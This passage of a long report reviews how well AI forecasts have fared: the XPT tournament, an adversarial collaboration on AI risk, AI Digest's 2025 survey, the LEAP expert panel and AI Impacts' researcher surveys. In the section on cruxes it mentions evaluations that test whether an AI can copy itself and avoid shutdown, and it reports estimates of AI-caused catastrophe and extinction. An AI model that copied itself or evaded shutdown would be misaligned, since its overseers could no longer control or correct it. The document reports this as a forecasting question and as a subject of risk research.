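The experts' lead disappears when all the resolved questions are included. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

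The climate questions help explain why the two groups scored about the same. Both were again wrong in the same direction, but this time they expected too much.

| Result for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

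Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or specialists may just tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation happened to be more accurate. Four correlated questions are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

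The average individual participant also failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the recent trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, trying to outdo the rules can improve a forecast only a little but can make it much worse. A minority of the questions were about AI, where "no change" is a weak rule.

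Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to around the 84th percentile. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they didn't beat the trend. A median cancels errors that point in different directions but can't remove an error that most of the group shares, so combining the superforecasters' answers would not have corrected their forecasts for AI.

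### What the prizes bought

Steinhardt had expected AI experts to do badly. In 2022 his impression from informal conversations was that researchers underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. When AI experts wrote down probabilities for the XPT, with a small reward for being right, they did better than the superforecasters. He attributes their doing better than he expected partly to effort and partly to selection, since people who volunteer a forecast may know more than those who don't.

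Forecasters' answers can be careless when there are no prizes and no discussion, as Hadshar's figures from a survey after the XPT show. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, which can't be right because the later deadline includes the earlier one. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072.

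Fixed questions are useful because nobody can reinterpret a forecast afterwards, but their wording has to anticipate many possible disputes. In August 2023, a reader told Steinhardt that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH using a program that runs code. Another reader objected that the benchmark's rules excluded calculators, while a third found no such restriction in the Metaculus question.

The drawbacks of these tournaments are largely about who takes part. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the XPT's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which the danger from AI is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These experts were also willing to spend months debating existential risks,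 so their views may differ from those of AI researchers in general. The best-informed people sometimes have to skip a question. One contestant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before the public did.

Long-range tournaments also take years to score. Most of the XPT's questions are still open, and its next large group resolves in 2030. By then the forecasts will be eight years old and will describe what people believed before ChatGPT. To get results sooner, Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Questions can also go out of date quickly. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger's review of their own predictions, reports that several AI systems had perfect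 scores there in July 2026.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about catastrophe?

The XPT's participants disagreed most about the distant future. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. The people who did best on the 38 resolved questions did not all lean the same way on extinction.

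The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk, and none was statistically significant. When it divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups did not hold systematically different views about risk.

This is weaker evidence of no connection than it may appear. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to be statistically significant, and luck in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.1. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI. A modest connection between accuracy on AI and beliefs about AI risk could therefore exist without appearing in these figures. For now, neither side can cite its record as a reason to trust its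 forecasts for 2100.

However, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. They might have had better judgment. Or perhaps people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what others think, in which case the result is weak evidence about AI.

It is also hard to know how seriously to take the small probabilities. In a companion survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The institute's staff did not expect an effect of that size. One of them thought the answer format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

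The questions that resolve in 2030 may not do much to settle the disagreement either. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm the existence of AGI by then, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would leave the disagreement about where it is now.

### Why so few people changed their minds

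Four months of discussion, with money offered for good arguments, barely moved the two groups towards each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, since people who share evidence and trust each other's reasoning should converge. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would ever prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

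Some participants blamed the format, describing teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, hurried notes, and replies that took more than a week. One suspected that belonging to a team of experts or superforecasters made people stubborn.

During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38% for the date of advanced AI and by 42% for Bostrom's announcement. The AI experts' spread grew by 35% and 207%, but these figures come from only nine and five people, so a single changed forecast could produce such increases. The superforecasters may have learned from one another or drifted towards their own consensus, and the figures fit both explanations.

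In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller, more intensive project, summarised in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the research together. The 22 participants were 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They discussed the question in writing and on video calls. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

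Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed to that fall, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

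The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. More time and better conversation weren't enough to produce agreement, which suggests that the XPT's comment threads were not the only reason its forecasters continued to disagree. But the organisers had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and many of the worried group were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. People with less settled views might have changed their minds more.

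The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example of how informative a fairly good crux might be. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%, because a person with consistent beliefs who expected, on average, to move in one direction would have moved already.

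This helps to explain why the best question closed so little of the gap. The question was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would reassure the other side. For a typical pair of opponents, the expected gap shrank only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, the subjects that forecasters argue about most often, were even less useful.

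The two groups' forecasts were close over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within 1,000 years, by causing extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

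Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what humans have done to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Progress on benchmarks does little to show which starting point is right.

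For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though social pressure could produce the same answer. If several people in a group rely on one another in this way, a real discovery or one person's mistake could change all their minds.

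## The 2025 prediction survey and the LEAP expert panel

Two newer projects are producing results sooner than the XPT. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, collected forecasts for the end of 2025, and nearly all of them can now be checked. The LEAP panel has answered new questions roughly every month since summer 2025, and actual results have already passed some of its forecasts for 2026 and even 2030.

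### The people who answered the 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, at more than 10%.

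These views are common among people who work on AI safety but unusual elsewhere. The AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, which defined HLMI the same way, forecast it for 2047. So if AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI in some area, most other people probably did too.

### Five benchmarks

Respondents forecast the best score on five benchmarks. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, so some benchmarks have two baseline scores, one from before the announcement and one from after.

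| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
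| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were much closer than the Hypermind forecasts had been on MATH, and they didn't all miss in the same direction. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, though. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The later group also started from a number that was too high, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI resolved the question with its own tests, on which o3 never scored above 18.7%.

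Epoch AI's analyst made a bigger mistake on FrontierMath despite having more information. In May 2025 the analyst expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But these difficulty labels poorly predicted which problems an AI could solve, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer by informal reasoning.

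A few dozen respondents gave written reasons, which explain some of the misses. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and said the tasks looked hard. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified. They argued that companies compete on this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI considers both arguments sound and isn't sure why scores stopped near 81%, since the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast was 7.1 points too high, but a forecast of no change from o3's 71.7% would have been 9.2 points too low.

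The other two results, on OSWorld and RE-Bench, are less precise than they look. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores come from different tests. Respondents who forecast low OSWorld scores thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked, but a program can do many of them without looking at the screen. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible score.

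### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings for its own models. The company's 2023 framework had four levels, from low to critical.

| Danger | Change in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
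| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Three related questions are too few to show much. In the weapons forecast, a model could earn the "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving people with basic training meaningful help in making a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and it doesn't seem to have happened. They also doubted the second, but that was the one that raised the rating.

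The largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Only publicly reported figures counted towards the question, which also appeared on Metaculus as *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024).

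Some respondents may have been thinking of revenue for the whole year, which would be lower. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. The starting figure was a bigger problem. AI Digest had given $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old figure may account for about 40% of the miss.

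The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so extending the recent trend would also have produced too low a forecast.

By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%. Some of those who gave the highest forecasts expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number.

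### Who did best, and what it says about timelines

Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified contained the result, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Each percentage depends on a single outcome, so it can't establish whether respondents were well calibrated, but they seemed most overconfident about revenue.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

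The median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected HLMI in 2030. This is not a good reason to conclude that AI is on course for HLMI in 2030, an inference the AI Futures Project calls naive, because respondents who expected HLMI later scored just as well. Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI much later than Eli Lifland does, mainly because Erdil considers benchmark scores weaker evidence of how close it is.

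Lifland decided how questions resolved and which scoring method to use, so his forecasts stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Among his colleagues at the AI Futures Project who gave their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, although Kokotajlo was eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. The three gained most on Cybench and public concern, and lost most by overestimating results on RE-Bench or SWE-Bench Verified. These ranks may make the group look more accurate than it was, because staff could withhold their names.

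AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Entries closed on 25 January 2026, and the results will come after the year ends.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts of the sort policymakers would consult. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The second survey wave, in August and September 2025, drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

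Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. For questions with numerical answers, they usually give a middle estimate and a range, then explain their reasoning. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in these forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The forecasts of economists, computer scientists, people in industry and policy specialists differed little from one another as groups, so most of the disagreement is within professions.

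### LEAP's forecasts and the results so far

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd is a member of the panel, and the comparison includes Todd's own forecasts. The table also draws on the Institute's reports.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
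| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
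| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 (median expert) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Underestimates show up first in a count like this, because a forecast of the best score by 2030 can prove too low years early but can't prove too high until the deadline. Only one of the six questions, the one about work, has reached its deadline. But the early count doesn't excuse the FrontierMath forecast, which AI passed more than four years before its deadline.

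The FrontierMath figures in the table leave out Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents, who answered months earlier, had forecast the end-of-2025 score almost exactly. Todd gives two reasons for guessing too low. In 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number between the faster trend and the older one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, so scores that start low can seem to take off suddenly.

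The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less reliable because, as a reader pointed out, it rests on only 15 hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025, which means it solved five. When the survey opened, the best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The median expert was in effect predicting that the best model would solve two.

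A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each of the 15 problems would score between 13% and 53% (two to eight problems) about 95% of the time. Todd reports a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, probably on a different quarter's problems. The Institute will count the best score, so random variation between runs will tend to raise the result. Panellists needed to allow for that as well as for better models. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

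The panel's forecasts on METR's measure were too low, and a model had nearly reached the experts' year-end median before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours and wrote in October that this seemed on track.

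The question about work shows how a poor starting figure can mislead forecasters. Panellists saw an estimate that AI assisted 2% of American working hours, and most expected 4% by the end of 2025. Later research put the figure for November 2024 at about 4.1%, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. If the 5.7% measures the same thing, panellists underestimated the level of AI-assisted work but overestimated its growth, which was about 40% rather than the doubling they expected.

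Panellists answered the Millennium Prize question in August and September 2025. The prize covers seven famous mathematical problems, and a year later OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. The median expert had forecast a 60% chance by 2040. If spread evenly, that comes to about 4 percentage points a year, which would make a solution in any one year very unlikely. One early solution doesn't refute the forecast, though, because the forecast gave it some chance. Todd had put the chance by December 2027 at only 7%.

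### Which revenue figure

Revenue forecasts have been too low in both projects, but the figures aren't directly comparable because AI Digest's $30.4 billion for the end of 2025 included xAI, while LEAP's question covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) gives those two companies a combined $30 billion at the end of 2025 and $105 billion by August 2026.

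Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, which would leave about $40 billion of the August total for OpenAI. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for the end of 2026 was already $15 billion, or about 14%, below the August total.

Even *AI 2027*, which predicted very fast progress, guessed too low on how much AI companies would earn. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, about $27 billion less than Anthropic was earning by then. Todd may have guessed too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

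### From summer 2025 to spring 2026

LEAP asked the same people the same question twice, so changes in the panel's makeup don't affect the comparison. Panellists gave probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between the first wave in summer 2025 and the eighth in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

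About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. But the superforecasters' most common choice moved from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century", which was already the experts' most common choice. The gap between the two groups roughly halved. Both groups had seen the same new models, and the Institute had published the first results, so the superforecasters could have been responding to the new evidence or to the experts' answers.

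In the early waves, when experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. By 2026, superforecasters expected more progress than experts on several questions. They thought AI would reliably handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts thought it would take until 2030. Assuming AGI arrives this century, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. In the fifth wave, in early 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

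When the Institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) cites their written reasons. Many expected AI to win early because the human scores date from 2024, and because many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. Organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but its objection is fair, since forecasters can expect AI to beat a benchmark early without having a high opinion of it.

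By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark. Panellists were asked about AI beating superforecasters, which is a higher bar, but parity came well before any group's date for that, so even the early date now looks too late.

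### What "23%" meant

LEAP's most quoted figure is 23%, which the Institute first reported as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress. It came from one of the survey's hardest questions to interpret. Panellists read three long descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panellists then estimated what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each description as the best match.

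A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the mistake, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, worked through its consequences. The survey could have asked how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid" more than any other label, or what share of the panel will pick it. The Institute asked the third question, described the second in a footnote and reported the answer as if it had asked the first.

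The share of panellists someone expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. They should expect a share of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. This is also their best answer, because LEAP scores squared errors. If it scored absolute errors, their best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. By the same calculation, someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

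Few panellists are likely to have done that calculation in the middle of a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others gave a simple probability, so titotal thinks the result can't be interpreted even with the corrected wording.

The first version of the report had already spread by the time the Institute corrected it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still reporting a "23% chance" in December, a month after publication. The Institute defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone eventually decides whether it happened, and that a panel's vote is one way to decide. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say.

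Settling a forecast by a vote makes it scorable, but readers can't tell from one number how much reflects a panellist's view of AI and how much reflects their view of the panel. titotal suggests asking for both views, which would take more of panellists' time. Later questions are clearer in that they ask for a probability. In the eighth wave, the Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

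Bouchard also objected that the slow description was too ambitious. It included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, although Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. With no slower option, panellists might have treated this description as the minimum. The Institute replied that "best match" covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. But in the slow description, AI also rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which was out of date in mathematics by September 2026. By 2030, panellists may be choosing between descriptions that are each right about some abilities and wrong about others.

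### Later waves

The ninth and tenth waves, between May and July 2026, covered AI's dangers and benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing at least $100 billion by 2050. The public said 35%. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow.

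In that wave, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute didn't count this because the question's rule covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

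The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Anyone scoring these forecasts will first have to decide which scenario happened, the same problem that arose with the "23%" figure.

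The Institute has commented on individual results but doesn't seem to have published a full accuracy report on LEAP. Such a report would score every resolved question, including those Todd left out, and show whether experts, superforecasters or the public did best. The Institute has said it wants to identify the most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other topics. Many forecasts resolve at the end of December 2026, including those for LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and company revenue.

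## Surveys of AI researchers

LEAP repeatedly surveys the same experts and scores their answers. The older way to learn what the field expects is to survey many AI researchers and average the dates and probabilities they give. The respondents are anonymous and earn nothing for being right, but some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Earlier polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Most answered 20 years, 50 years or more than 50. The median was 50 years, or 2022. No AI system that year, including ChatGPT, which came out in November, could do everything an adult can, so the median forecast was too early.

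Later polls were small and mostly reached people with a special interest in the subject. The median date was 2040 among 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, and 2050 among 35 at a 2011 conference in Oxford. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected 170 answers from four groups, two of which had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. It is too early to score these forecasts because none of the dates has arrived.

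### Who answers the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was the third of four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts sent the first two rounds to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and emailed every author whose address it could find.

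| Round | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the 2024 round only in September 2026. The analysis covers 1,580 of the 2,052 respondents, because the others were invited by mistake. Some accounts give the 2022 round's HLMI date as 2059, the figure first published in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). AI Impacts later made small changes to its code and data cleaning, which moved the date by a year.

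The 15% response rate for 2023 leaves out about 1,600 addresses that didn't work. Counting them would make it 13.8%. If the 10% for 2024 includes dead addresses, 13.8% is the fairer comparison, and the response rate fell a little less than it seems.

In 2023, AI Impacts tested whether payment would get more replies to its survey by offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%, according to Grace.

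Grace and colleagues also looked up public details of 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so their low response rate probably made the overall date slightly too late. Staff at the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to have seen unreleased models, are probably under-represented too, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences that supply the invitation list.

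### The 13-year fall

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The 2023 survey invited researchers from more conferences, but that doesn't explain the shift, because those from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to the full sample's. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys is a more likely cause.

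Forecasts of 32 more specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less over the same period. They moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the forecasts had less room to move, but the sharpest change of opinion was still on the question that nobody could check.

The forecast date for full automation of labour has shifted even more. It moved 28 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Fewer people answer this question than the one about HLMI (774 against 1,714 in 2023), and some of their answers are centuries away.

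### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues turn each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable settings. They then average everyone's probabilities, year by year:

Group's probability by year *t* = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone will be feasible by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, and it may be a date that no respondent had in mind.

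A curve with two parameters can't always pass through all three points a respondent gives. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. Such distortions change the group's curve very little, because they largely average out.

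The choice between mean and median has a larger effect. Suppose three researchers give a 90%, a 3% and a 0% chance of HLMI by 2030. The mean is 31% and the median is 3%. For 2100 they say 100%, 97% and 10%, so the mean is 69% and the median is 97%. The mean rises early because a minority thinks HLMI is close, and levels off late because another minority thinks it is very far away. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and those answers lower the mean even for distant dates.

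### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups. Half the respondents are given fixed probabilities and asked for the years, while the other half are given fixed years and asked for the probabilities. If people had settled beliefs, the two versions would produce the same curve.

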